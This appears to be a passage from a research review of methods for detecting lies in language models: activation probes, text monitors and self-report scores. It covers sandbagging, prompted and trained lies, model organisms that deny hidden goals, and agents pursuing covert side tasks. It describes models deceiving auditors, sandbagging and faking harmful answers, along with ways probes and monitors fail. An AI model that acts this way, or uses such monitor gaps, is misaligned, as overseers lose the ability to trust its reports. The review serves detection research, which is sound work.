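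The probes had learned to recognise which model wrote the text. Lin and colleagues confirmed this by giving the probes only honest text from two different models. The probes still distinguished the models with high accuracy. Researchers who train a lying model and an honest counterpart separately, as Hollinsworth and colleagues did for their two denying models, have to rule out the same explanation.

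Text monitors had a similar problem. Their suspicion scores correlated at −0.66 with whether the answers were correct, so the monitors tended to treat wrong answers as suspicious. A sandbagging model gives wrong answers, but so does a model that can't do the task, and an overseer testing for sandbagging needs to distinguish the two.

To avoid these confounds, Lin and colleagues also tried a method that checks how consistent a model is across contexts. It caught 67% of the sandbagging with a 5% false-positive rate. So the text contained some evidence of sandbagging, though the first detector had hardly used it.

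### Reading the instruction to lie

Using a single model doesn't remove every difference between the two sets. In most experiments the model lies because a prompt tells it to, so a detector can succeed by recognising the prompt's effects. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found direct evidence of this in four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once after being told to be honest and once after being told to answer falsely. Probes separated the two sets with an AUROC of at least 0.998.

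But in 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive cases, the model had given the correct answer despite its instructions. The probe scored these cases just like the real lies. For the largest model, its AUROC was 1.000 on the real lies and 0.998 on these correct answers. Under the same instructions, whether the model actually lied made almost no difference to the probe's score.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions honestly and is told to lie on 100 more, but lies on only 65 of those. A detector that perfectly identifies the instruction to lie flags all 65 lies and also 35 true answers. Its correlation with lying is fairly high, at 0.69, but depends entirely on lies and instructions occurring together, so the detector would miss any lie the model told without being instructed to.

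Kumar suggests that the probe may detect an intention to deceive, which the model has even when it fails to lie. That would make the probe useful for some purposes, but the experiment can't show whether the probe detects this intention or a simpler trace of the prompt.

Kumar then told the models to answer in eight styles, including those of a pirate, a poet and a robot. The probes' average AUROC fell to 0.76 for the 4-billion-parameter model and to 0.485 for the largest one, slightly worse than guessing. The larger models followed the style instructions more faithfully, which probably removed more of the cues the probes relied on.

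More varied training data helped. Kumar trained new probes on the plain answers plus four of the styles, and tested them on the other four. For the largest model, the results on those four unseen styles were:

| Layer that the probe reads | Training data | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original layer | Plain answers | 0.485 |
| Newly selected layer | Plain answers | 0.921 |
| Newly selected layer | Plain answers and four styles | 0.983 |

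Kumar concludes that the fragility came from narrow training data. The table supports a weaker claim, because most of the improvement came with the change of layer, before any styles were added. The varied data then raised the AUROC from 0.921 to 0.983, still a substantial gain. But every style included instructions to lie, so, as Kumar acknowledges, the better probe may just detect those instructions more reliably.

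Kumar did rule out one other correlate, the model's uncertainty about its next word, which tends to be higher when models lie. The probe's scores had a correlation with uncertainty of at most 0.45 in absolute value, and removing the part of the signal that uncertainty could explain lowered the AUROC by no more than 0.004.

### Lies that come from training

A model with a hidden goal would lie without being instructed to in its prompt, so Cooney and colleagues tested detectors on both prompted lies and lies that came from training.

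For the prompted lies, they used trivia questions that a model answers correctly when nothing pushes it to lie. They paired the questions with 64 prompts that encourage honesty and 64 that encourage lying through pressure, role-play or direct orders. Half of the lying prompts also told the model to keep up the lie if challenged. They ran this test on 31 publicly available models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters.

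For the trained lies, they built 13 model organisms from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. These included the models that invent citations or believe they know the user's gender, as well as one that steers users away from harming animals, one that flatters Anthropic researchers, one that promotes itself, and one that deliberately does badly at maths, but only in English. To make each organism, they wrote a prompt describing the behaviour and collected the model's replies to about 2,000 questions under that prompt. They then had another model tidy up the replies and trained the original model on them without the prompt.

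In the tests, they discarded replies whose chain of thought showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. They also checked whether the belief affected tasks unlike those in training. The gender models built on the older Qwen model acted on their belief in 60% of such tasks, and those built on the newer one did so in 78%. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions. By comparison, a model that other researchers had trained to believe the user was female assumed a man 23% of the time.

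The audit questions included a control. A gender model lied when asked whether it knew the user's gender, but answered honestly when asked whether it knew the user's age or hair colour. The lies and the honest answers therefore came from the same model and had much the same form.

Cooney and colleagues measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest answers it doesn't flag. Random guessing scores 0.5. The figures are medians, except for the judge's results on prompted lies, which are for the two Qwen models.

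| Detector | What it reads | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | Activations averaged over the reply, following Goldowsky-Dill's recipe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations as the model answers yes or no to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated-questions classifier | How far the model leans towards yes or no on 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
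| Chain-of-thought judge | The reasoning and the reply, which GPT-5.5 Pro grades for lying | 0.95 and 0.97 | 0.82 |

On prompted lies, all four detectors did better with more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. On trained lies, two of them did little better than guessing. The Apollo probe failed partly because its threshold, which was set on everyday requests, was badly wrong for audit questions. It still ranked many trained lies above honest answers, with an AUROC of 0.75.

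To find out what caused the drop, Cooney and colleagues put the gender behaviour back into a prompt and gave it to an ordinary Qwen model. The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier still scored about 0.5, so they couldn't detect this kind of lie even with an instruction present. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, so the training seems to have caused its drop. They had fitted a new probe to each organism, so the drop wasn't just a probe from one model failing on another. It may have happened because this probe, like Kumar's, relied partly on traces of an instruction to lie.

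The judge's 0.82 is the best result, but the test favoured it because the judge reads the model's reasoning and the test included only cases where that reasoning showed the hidden belief. Its results on prompted lies show how much it depends on that reasoning. On four older models that don't write out their reasoning before they answer (Llama 3.3 70B and three versions of Gemma), the judge scored between 0.52 and 0.60, while the Apollo probe scored between 0.74 and 0.84. The judge is therefore a very good proxy for lying when models write out their lies before answering, and nobody had asked the models that did so here to hide them.

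Asking a model "did you lie?" also works only if the model can report accurately on itself. Llama 3.3 70B, which researchers used for many earlier model organisms, confessed to hidden behaviours it didn't have. For each of four behaviours, it did so on 7 or 8 of 40 questions, while two Qwen models did so on at most 1.

### The weak hope and the strong hope

How much these failures matter depends on what the overseer wants from the detector. A correlate of lying is enough for the *weak hope* that Cooney and colleagues describe, because a flag only has to point auditors to something they can check with other tools. If a detector has a balanced accuracy of 0.65 and equal error rates for lies and honest answers, a flag multiplies the odds of a lie by 0.65/0.35, or about 1.9. This is weak evidence, but it could help an auditor decide which of fifty denials to examine first.

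The *strong hope* is to make confident claims about what a model believes, whether or not it is being honest, such as that there is at least a 95% probability that it does not believe it has a certain goal. Developers could use these claims to argue that a model is safe to release. Such claims would also help overseers interpret misbehaviour. A single dangerous action might be a mistake that is unlikely to happen again, but evidence that the model also had a misaligned goal would be a reason to expect more dangerous actions.

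Suppose the overseer starts with even odds that the model is lying about the goal, and the detector doesn't flag the model's denial. If the detector's two error rates are equal, the remaining probability of a lie is one minus the balanced accuracy. That is 35% for the Did-You-Lie probe and 18% for the judge, but the claim allows only 5%. Cooney and colleagues tuned their probes heavily, but the best one reached only 0.91 on GLM 5.1, one of the most capable models in the test, even for prompted lies.

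If the detector read a correlate of lying, a higher score on these tests wouldn't be enough, because the correlate might accompany lying less often in a new model. Nobody can check this for a model whose lies are still undiscovered. Under the weak hope, this uncertainty is acceptable because another tool can catch the mistake. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current methods are far from achieving the strong hope and that the weak hope remains plausible.

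### Detectors that fail on new kinds of lies

A detector with more capacity than a probe might learn what lies have in common. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a project with Anthropic, by training whole language models to read a transcript and answer whether it contained a lie.

The researchers collected about 200,000 examples in 12 settings where models lie under pressure. In one, a model had to choose a chess move after learning that its developers would delete it if it played too well. In another, they gave a model examples in which a star marked the right answer, then put the star beside a wrong one. Models often chose the starred answer and justified it without mentioning the star.

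Hopkins and colleagues trained detectors based on Gemma 3 on half of the lie types and tested them on both halves. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training but stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on new types, barely better than asking the untrained model. Neither combining more datasets nor training longer helped. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples.

In one of the exceptions, a detector trained on models that falsely denied they could do a task with text-based pictures also worked on the chess cases, where models again pretended to be less able than they were. Detectors trained on factual lies didn't work on role-play. The apparent similarity between two settings was a better predictor of success than the researchers' own categories of lies.

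They offer three explanations for the failure:

- The model may have no access to the real reason for its answer. If the star determined its choice but that information never reached the part of the computation that wrote the explanation, the model made up a reason without knowing that it was false.
- Some of the lies may be reflexes, as Smith and colleagues had warned. An unsure model may simply agree with the user.
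- Some contexts, such as playing a company's spokesperson, may change what the model believes, which was another of their warnings.

The first explanation has some independent support. Models judged transcripts more accurately when asked whether another AI had lied than when asked whether they had lied themselves, as we would expect if looking inward gave them no advantage. But the difference could have other causes, such as a reluctance to break character.

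Under any of these explanations, some of the examples labelled as lies were not statements the model believed to be false. The labels were certainly unreliable. When GPT-5 checked them with full information, it changed about 25% of them, and 46% in one of the sycophancy settings. Similarly, in an earlier benchmark, Cooney and colleagues found that an automated check disputed 34% of the labels in one set of supposed lies. If many of the supposed lies weren't lies, they may have had no common feature for a detector to find. In that case, the high score on familiar types must have come partly from surface features of each setting. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these detectors were proxies, but weak evidence that real lies have no common feature.

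Asking a much larger model worked far better. Qwen3-235B detected its own lies with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 without special training. Some of these cases were easy, though, because the system prompt told the model to lie, and a detector that could see the prompt could identify the lie from that instruction alone.

### One kind of deception or several

Natarajan and colleagues interpret such failures differently. They argue that deception comes in several kinds, each needing its own detector. If so, a probe that catches bluffs but misses concealment might be detecting bluffing directly.

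They took 16 types of deception, including white lies, evasion and forgery, from an existing classification and wrote an honest prompt and a deceptive prompt for each. They trained a probe on each pair, mostly with the model Gemma 2 9B, and tested the probes on ten datasets.

| Choice of probe | Average AUROC on the ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill's general prompts | 0.689 |
| The single best probe, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 |
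| The best type-specific probe for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

The last row overstates the method's performance, because the best of many probes on a dataset will look good partly by luck. To check this, the researchers picked the best probe on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half. It came first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so the differences between the probes were partly real. They also generated new examples of each type, and the matching probe ranked among the top three for 8 of the 16 types, compared with about 3 by chance.

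But the types overlap a lot. Scores from the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies had an average correlation of 0.85 with one another. If there are several kinds of deception inside the model, there are probably far fewer than 16.

Natarajan and colleagues also found that the choice of prompts explained 71% of the variation in how well probes performed, while the choice of factual statements explained 2.5%. They take this as evidence that probes detect the intention to deceive. But these probes learn to predict which prompt the model received, so the prompts would matter most even if the probes didn't detect any intention.

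Kumar's results give some support to the idea that there are several kinds of lie. In the largest Gemma 3 model, a probe trained on instructed lies about facts had an AUROC of only 0.147 on the MASK honesty benchmark, so it usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than dishonest ones. Retraining the probes at the layer that worked best for the new type of lie didn't improve their average performance on other types.

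But the existence of several kinds of deception can explain only why a detector misses unfamiliar lies. It can't explain why Lin's probes separated two sets of honest text, or why a probe for factual lies stopped working when the model told the same sort of lies while talking like a pirate. In those cases, the detectors must have been responding to something correlated with deception rather than to deception itself. Both accounts could be true, since a detector could respond to a correlate of just one kind of lie.

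Using separate detectors also requires the overseer to either know in advance which kind of deception to expect or run every detector. Sixteen detectors with independent errors and a 1% false-positive rate each would together flag about 15% of harmless replies. Training one probe on a mixture of the types doesn't clearly help. When Cooney and colleagues tried this on their prompted lies, median balanced accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.81. It rose from 0.84 to 0.92 on one Qwen model and fell from 0.95 to 0.82 on another.

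### Controls that tell a direct detector from a proxy

The general method is to find cases where the lie and the suspected correlate come apart. For an instruction to lie, there are four combinations:

| | The model lies | The model tells the truth |
|---|---|---|
| **Instructed to lie** | Ordinary prompted lies | Kumar's failed lies |
| **Not instructed to lie** | Cooney's trained models | Ordinary honest answers |

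Most training sets for lie detectors contain only lies that a model was told to tell and honest answers given without such an instruction. On these examples, a detector of lies and a detector of instructions to lie give the same readings. To tell them apart, researchers also need lies from models trained to lie without being instructed to, and answers from models that were told to lie but failed to. A detector that measures lying directly should flag the uninstructed lies but not the failed attempts.

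The same table works for other correlates. For the identity of the model, researchers need lies and honest answers from the same model. They also need honest answers from two different models, which a direct detector should be unable to tell apart (an AUROC of about 0.5). For wrong answers, they need honest mistakes to compare with deliberate ones. Lin and colleagues recommend all of these controls for future work. For style and role-play, researchers need honest fiction and sarcasm, as well as lies in a plain style. Gupta and colleagues advise researchers to write down two to five rival explanations at the start and then test them.

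Each control set also has to be fairly large. Researchers would need about 300 sarcastic replies, with none flagged, to show with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate on sarcasm is below 1%.

Researchers can also intervene on the model. If a probe has found the representation that produces lies, weakening that representation should make the model lie less while leaving its other abilities intact. Success would be good evidence that the probe reads something involved in lying. Failure would be less informative because, as Gupta and colleagues note, the direction that best predicts a behaviour often differs from the one that best controls it.

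Each control rules out only the correlates that someone thought to test. Researchers can partly make up for this by having a separate team run the final test. That team builds new lying models by a different method and doesn't tell the detector's designers what the method is. Cooney and colleagues recommend such contests, and would let the team train its models against the detector, but they haven't yet put their own detectors through one.

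## Whether a model's internals tell more than its text

A probe could pass all of these controls and still be unnecessary, because an overseer might learn just as much by reading the transcript. To find out whether the probe adds anything, we can compare

P(lie | transcript, probe score) with P(lie | transcript).

If a probe's reading never changes the probability that the model has the unwanted property once the transcript is known, the overseer can use whichever of the two takes fewer resources. If the reading sometimes does change it, the activations contain evidence that the transcript lacks. The data-processing inequality doesn't settle which case holds, because it allows the activations to contain exactly as much information as the text.

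Suppose half the denials in a batch are lies, and they read exactly like the honest ones. Someone who has only the text can give each denial just a 50% chance of being a lie. If a probe of the model's internals flags 94% of lies and 3% of honest denials, that probability rises to 97% for a flagged denial and falls to 6% for an unflagged one. The probe adds little if a model writes that its tests passed and the reader notices a message in the transcript showing that they failed.

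A text monitor can overlook evidence in a model's output, so a probe of the model's internals can outperform it even when the text contains all the evidence. In that case, a better monitor would match the probe, which it couldn't do if the evidence were missing from the text.

### Contextual and introspective falsehoods

Hollinsworth and colleagues draw nearly the same distinction in their October 2026 study. They call a falsehood *contextual* if the transcript contains clear evidence against what the model says, as with the failed tests. All other knowing falsehoods are *introspective*, and labelling one requires knowledge about the model. For example, researchers can remove whatever pressure the model is under and see whether its answer changes.

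Contextual falsehoods are much easier to collect than introspective ones because their labels don't depend on which model is speaking. The researchers therefore trained their probes on contextual falsehoods and tested whether the probes also detected introspective ones.

Their dataset, FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), has 163,016 labelled transcripts from 28 sources, half of them with a falsehood in the final reply. About three-quarters are existing conversations with an added question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and a "Yes" or "No" answer. A probe can't get these right just by detecting a lie in the first answer, because a model that then admits the lie is being honest. Most of the rest come from models that played deception games, had instructions to lie, or continued a conversation in which the assistant had already behaved badly. The researchers estimate that 0.74% of the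 labels are wrong, based on a stronger model's verdicts. The dataset's main weaknesses are that most of the conversations are artificial and only 5.5% include any reasoning.

They trained four kinds of probe, all of which read six of the model's layers:

- The simplest fits a logistic regression to the last token at each layer and averages the six scores.
- Another does the same with a small neural network in place of the regression.
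- A third reads every token of the last question and reply. It uses the average activations and a summary of how they vary together from token to token.
- The *axial* probe is a small transformer, the kind of network that language models are built on. It looks for patterns across both tokens and layers, and has about 7 million parameters, compared with tens of thousands for the simplest probe.

The researchers usually add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" before using a probe, and write the answer themselves. They run the probe once with "Yes" and once with "No", then subtract one score from the other, which cancels anything the topic or style adds to both. FAR.AI's deception team had called it an open question whether detectors can work on words the model did not choose, and in these experiments they often could.

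### Watching agents

The researchers first used the probes to monitor agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. Every agent had an ordinary task, and in some runs its instructions also included a hidden side task the user hadn't asked for. The text monitors scored how suspicious the agent's visible messages and actions were, from 0 to 100.

On the SHADE-Arena benchmark, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best text monitor. On BashArena the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. These differences are small, but the gap was much larger at a false-positive rate of 1%. Performance at low rates matters because an overseer who checks thousands of steps can tolerate few false alarms. The table gives the share of steps flagged on BashArena, counting from when the agent began its side task.

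| Agent | Claude Haiku 5.5 as monitor | Agent's own model as monitor | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 35% | 42% | 73% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 51% | 0% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 48% | 76% | 92% |

Some of this gap comes from how the monitors assign scores. Nemotron-3 Ultra gave the maximum score to just over 1% of harmless steps, so no threshold could hold its false-positive rate to 1%. The ranking could also change at a higher false-positive rate. With Nemotron as the agent on SHADE-Arena, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged nothing at a 1% false-positive rate, but at 5% it caught 89% of the harmful steps, compared with 79% for the best probe, so neither detector dominates the other in Blackwell's sense. The researchers also set each threshold on the same steps they used for testing, so all the detectors would probably do somewhat worse in practice.

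The comparison was also uneven because the monitors couldn't see the agent's reasoning or instructions, whereas the probes read activations from a model that had those instructions in its input. The probes might therefore have detected the instruction to do a side task, much as Kumar's probes detected the instruction to lie. This can't be the whole explanation, because a probe that recognised only the instruction would also have flagged every harmless step that agents took before starting the side task. Those steps made up about a third of all harmless steps for Qwen3.5-397B on SHADE-Arena.

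Much of the evidence was also in the text. On BashArena, a search for phrases such as "side task" found a match in 20% to 67% of Qwen3.5-397B's runs with a side task, depending on the side task. These experiments are good evidence that probes can be useful monitors, but weak evidence that probes detect anything missing from the text.

The probes did better on larger models. On the smallest Qwen model, with 2 billion parameters, no probe caught more than 14% of the SHADE-Arena steps at a 1% false-positive rate. More training data also helped, although going from 39,000 to 153,000 transcripts usually raised AUROC by less than 0.03. With at least 15,000 transcripts, drawing the same number from more sources made almost no difference.

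### Evidence that text monitors miss

Text monitors can also fail because they lack the knowledge needed to assess an answer. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) describes models that respond to harmful requests with answers that sound dangerous but are deliberately useless. When the researchers gave more than 80 models an explicit choice between refusing, complying and faking an answer, many chose to fake it. The researchers then instructed the models to write fake answers and had eight language models judge whether those answers were harmful. The fakes fooled all eight judges, and more capable models wrote more convincing ones.

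Linear probes could detect the difference. To check this, the researchers told QwQ-32B to give wrong answers to maths problems, but it sometimes gave the right answer anyway. The probes reliably separated the two cases, although the instruction was the same in both. Kumar's probes failed this test. The fake harmful answers also had probe scores similar to those of the deliberately wrong maths answers. When the researchers changed the activations along the direction that the probe had found, the model's dishonesty changed too, so the probe was probably measuring something that helped to cause it.

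But an expert could have recognised the fakes from the text. One, for example, relied on chemicals that don't exist. The probes did better here because the model contained knowledge that its judges lacked. This advantage should last as long as overseers have to rely on monitors with less knowledge than the models they check.

Hollinsworth and colleagues found a similar advantage with political censorship. They tested six models developed in China on questions about subjects such as Hong Kong and Tiananmen Square. On all but the smallest model, every probe separated deceptive answers from truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98. But Claude Haiku 4.5 had labeled the answers by reading only the questions and answers, so a text monitor that knew the facts could also have identified the deceptive ones. The probes are useful here to an overseer whose only monitors are censored in the same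 way.

Monitors can also do surprisingly well with very little text. The research organisation EleutherAI showed this in 2026 with 120 trivia questions. Gemma 3 27B had always answered 60 of them correctly and the other 60 incorrectly. The researchers paired every question with the same reply, "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one," which was a lie for the first 60 and true for the rest. Three judges still distinguished the lies from the true replies, with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76.

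The judges apparently used their own knowledge to estimate Gemma's, since language models are trained on similar texts and tend to have similar knowledge. When EleutherAI compared only questions on which a judge's knowledge was the same, the judge's verdicts were no longer distinguishable from chance. So a monitor can sometimes use the question to detect a lie even when the reply gives no sign of one.

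EleutherAI was also one of 19 teams in a July 2026 lie-detection contest, which provides a rough test of whether internals add information. Its best text-only detector had an average AUROC of 0.926. A version that also used the model's output probabilities and, for some transcripts, a linear probe reached 0.945. A rival team scored slightly higher in both categories, with about 0.95 from text alone and 0.97 with internals. For both teams, access to internals added only about 0.02.

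EleutherAI suggests that text did so well partly because most of the lies were about facts a judge could check. Probes on their own were much less reliable. When EleutherAI later tested five linear probes on a wider range of datasets, each probe ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies on at least one dataset.

### The same denial from two models

A judge's knowledge of the world helps much less when a model is talking about itself. In EleutherAI's tests, judges did no better than chance on denials that couldn't be checked against facts outside the model.

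The strongest evidence for probes comes from the two models that both deny having the same hidden goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the lying one to recommend a fictional company, Bird Labs, to customers who ask about renting GPUs (the processors that run AI models). If the transcripts are identical, any monitor that reads only the transcript must treat them alike, so at every threshold

true-positive rate = false-positive rate.

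Its AUROC is therefore 0.5, however capable it is, compared with the probe's 0.995.

A second comparison used only the Bird Labs model, with questions about goals it has and goals it lacks. The probe flagged 94% of the model's lies and no more than 2% of its honest denials. Differences in training between models can't explain this gap, but the lies and honest denials were answers to different questions, which could explain it.

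A third comparison kept both the model and the questions the same. The Bird Labs model has its goal only when a line in its system prompt says the user is an enterprise customer. If that line says the user has a free account, the model behaves like the original one, and its denial is true. The probe flagged only 2% of these denials. It therefore responded to the combination of question and customer type that makes the denial a lie, not to either one alone. It could still have been reacting to a habit of concealment that the model had practised in exactly those conversations. The result also comes from a single model that the researchers built themselves, so it may not apply to goals that arise in other ways.

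The argument that text monitors can only guess applies to a monitor that sees nothing but the denial. An overseer can also test how each model behaves in other conversations. The model recommended Bird Labs to enterprise customers in answer to 158 of 159 questions about GPUs, so any enterprise customer who asked one would probably notice. But the overseer would have to think of asking about GPUs, and would have to ask as an enterprise customer, because the model never recommended Bird Labs to users with free accounts.

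The probe has the same weakness. The model would deny the goal to an auditor with a free account, and the probe wouldn't flag the denial, even though the same model misleads other customers. The denial isn't a lie, so the probe's result is correct, but the auditor wanted to know whether the model had the goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues describe such cases in terms of *personas*, different characters that a model can adopt. If only one persona has the harmful goal, a probe may find nothing while another is active. They think this is currently the main obstacle to using probes for ambitious audits before deployment.

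The researchers kept only lies that a monitor had flagged after reading the chain of thought, then removed the chain of thought before running the probe. A monitor that could read the reasoning would therefore have caught every lie in the test. The result shows that activations can provide information beyond a model's visible answer, which would matter more if models stopped writing readable reasoning.

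### A simpler method that did as well

The researchers ran the comparison between a model's own goal and other goals on eight model organisms, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. A much simpler score, which they call self-report, did about as well as the axial probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against the probe's 0.908. To compute it, they ask the model "Did you respond truthfully?" and compare the probabilities it gives to "No" and "Yes". The model may be very likely to say "Yes" whether or not it lied, but "No" tends to be more likely after a lie.

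The table gives results for five of the eight models. The last two columns show the share of lies flagged at a false-positive rate of at most 2%.

| Hidden behaviour | AUROC, probe | AUROC, self-report | Lies flagged, probe | Lies flagged, self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends Bird Labs | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% | 89% |
| Assumes the user is female | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% | 74% |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% | 7% |
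| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% | 43% |
| Does badly at maths in English | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% | 6% |
| Median of all eight | 0.91 | 0.91 | 40% | 39% |

The Bird Labs model was by far the easiest for the probe. On a typical model organism, the probe missed most of the lies at this threshold. Each method did well on different models, so an overseer might catch more lies by using both.

Self-report needs only the probabilities of two possible words, not the model's activations. In another test, a model had given the same answer ten times out of ten, and the prompt then falsely said that an answer key marked a different one. The model switched its answer, and the researchers wrote on its behalf that it would have answered the same way without the key. For Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, self-report and the axial probe both detected this falsehood almost perfectly. The probes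 had a clearer advantage over self-report when monitoring agents. Self-report may also be easier to defeat, because training a model to deny something changes its word probabilities directly.

### The maths model

The probe did worst on the model that deliberately does badly at maths. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that this model may not have fully believed it had that goal. In its reasoning, it describes itself as "trained to underperform", whereas the other models tend to state their beliefs directly, for example that the user is male. An *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, also did worst on this model. When the researchers put an example of the model's deliberately bad maths earlier in the conversation, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93.

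This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because if we treat every missed lie as a case where the model didn't hold the belief, no result could count against the probe. The oracle also reached 0.80 on the same denials, so the activations contained some evidence that the probe missed. The improvement to 0.93 doesn't show that internals add anything to text, because a text monitor could also have noticed the wrong answer.

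### Why earlier probes did worse

Cooney and colleagues' earlier probes did much worse on trained lies, including those from these seven organisms. Some of the difference comes from the choice of measure, because their best probe had a median AUROC of 0.75 but a balanced accuracy of 0.65. Under similar conditions, with the same kind of control questions, the axial probe had a median of 0.94.

According to the appendices to the FIBS study, much of this 0.19 gap comes from probe design. Cooney and colleagues' best probe read one token at one layer. When Hollinsworth and colleagues limited their probes to a single layer and token, the median fell to between 0.74 and 0.86, depending on the layer. Their richer design therefore explains between about half and all of the gap.

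The researchers haven't separated the remaining causes. One could be the training data, because Cooney and colleagues trained their probe on answers about which country a city is in, while the FIBS transcripts are much more varied. The two groups also read the activations at different points and didn't test exactly the same set of models. The newer probe did worse on the maths model, though, scoring 0.70 compared with about 0.74 for the older one.

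This comparison provides little evidence about whether internals reveal more than text. The probes read activations with the chain of thought still in the conversation, and that reasoning revealed the goal in every lie. The median of 0.91 with the reasoning removed is more relevant.

### Cost and access

If a probe and a text monitor are about equally informative, the probe usually takes less compute to run. An agent computes its activations anyway, and the axial probe adds a network of about 7 million parameters. When Qwen3.5-397B monitors its own transcripts, it uses 17 billion parameters for every token, and it has to reread the transcript and reason about it at each step. Text monitoring took so much compute that the researchers had the separate monitors score only about a quarter of the steps on BashArena. The probes scored all of them, although each score required the agent's model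 to process an extra question and two possible answers.

Probes take more work to set up than text monitors. Researchers have to train a new probe for each model, which means running the training transcripts through that model and recording its activations. Researchers can use a text monitor on a new model immediately, and its output can include a written explanation of what looked suspicious.

The commercial monitors also sometimes refused to score the transcripts. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to score about half of the steps in which Qwen3.5-397B was pursuing or had already begun its side task on SHADE-Arena, compared with about 5% of the harmless steps. Most of the refusals cited rules about cybersecurity, which a probe does not have. The researchers counted a refusal as the highest level of suspicion, but someone using the monitor in practice would get no explanation of what the agent had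 done.

Self-report could be a compromise for outsiders who can't read a commercial model's activations. A company could share the model's probabilities of "Yes" and "No" without sharing the activations.
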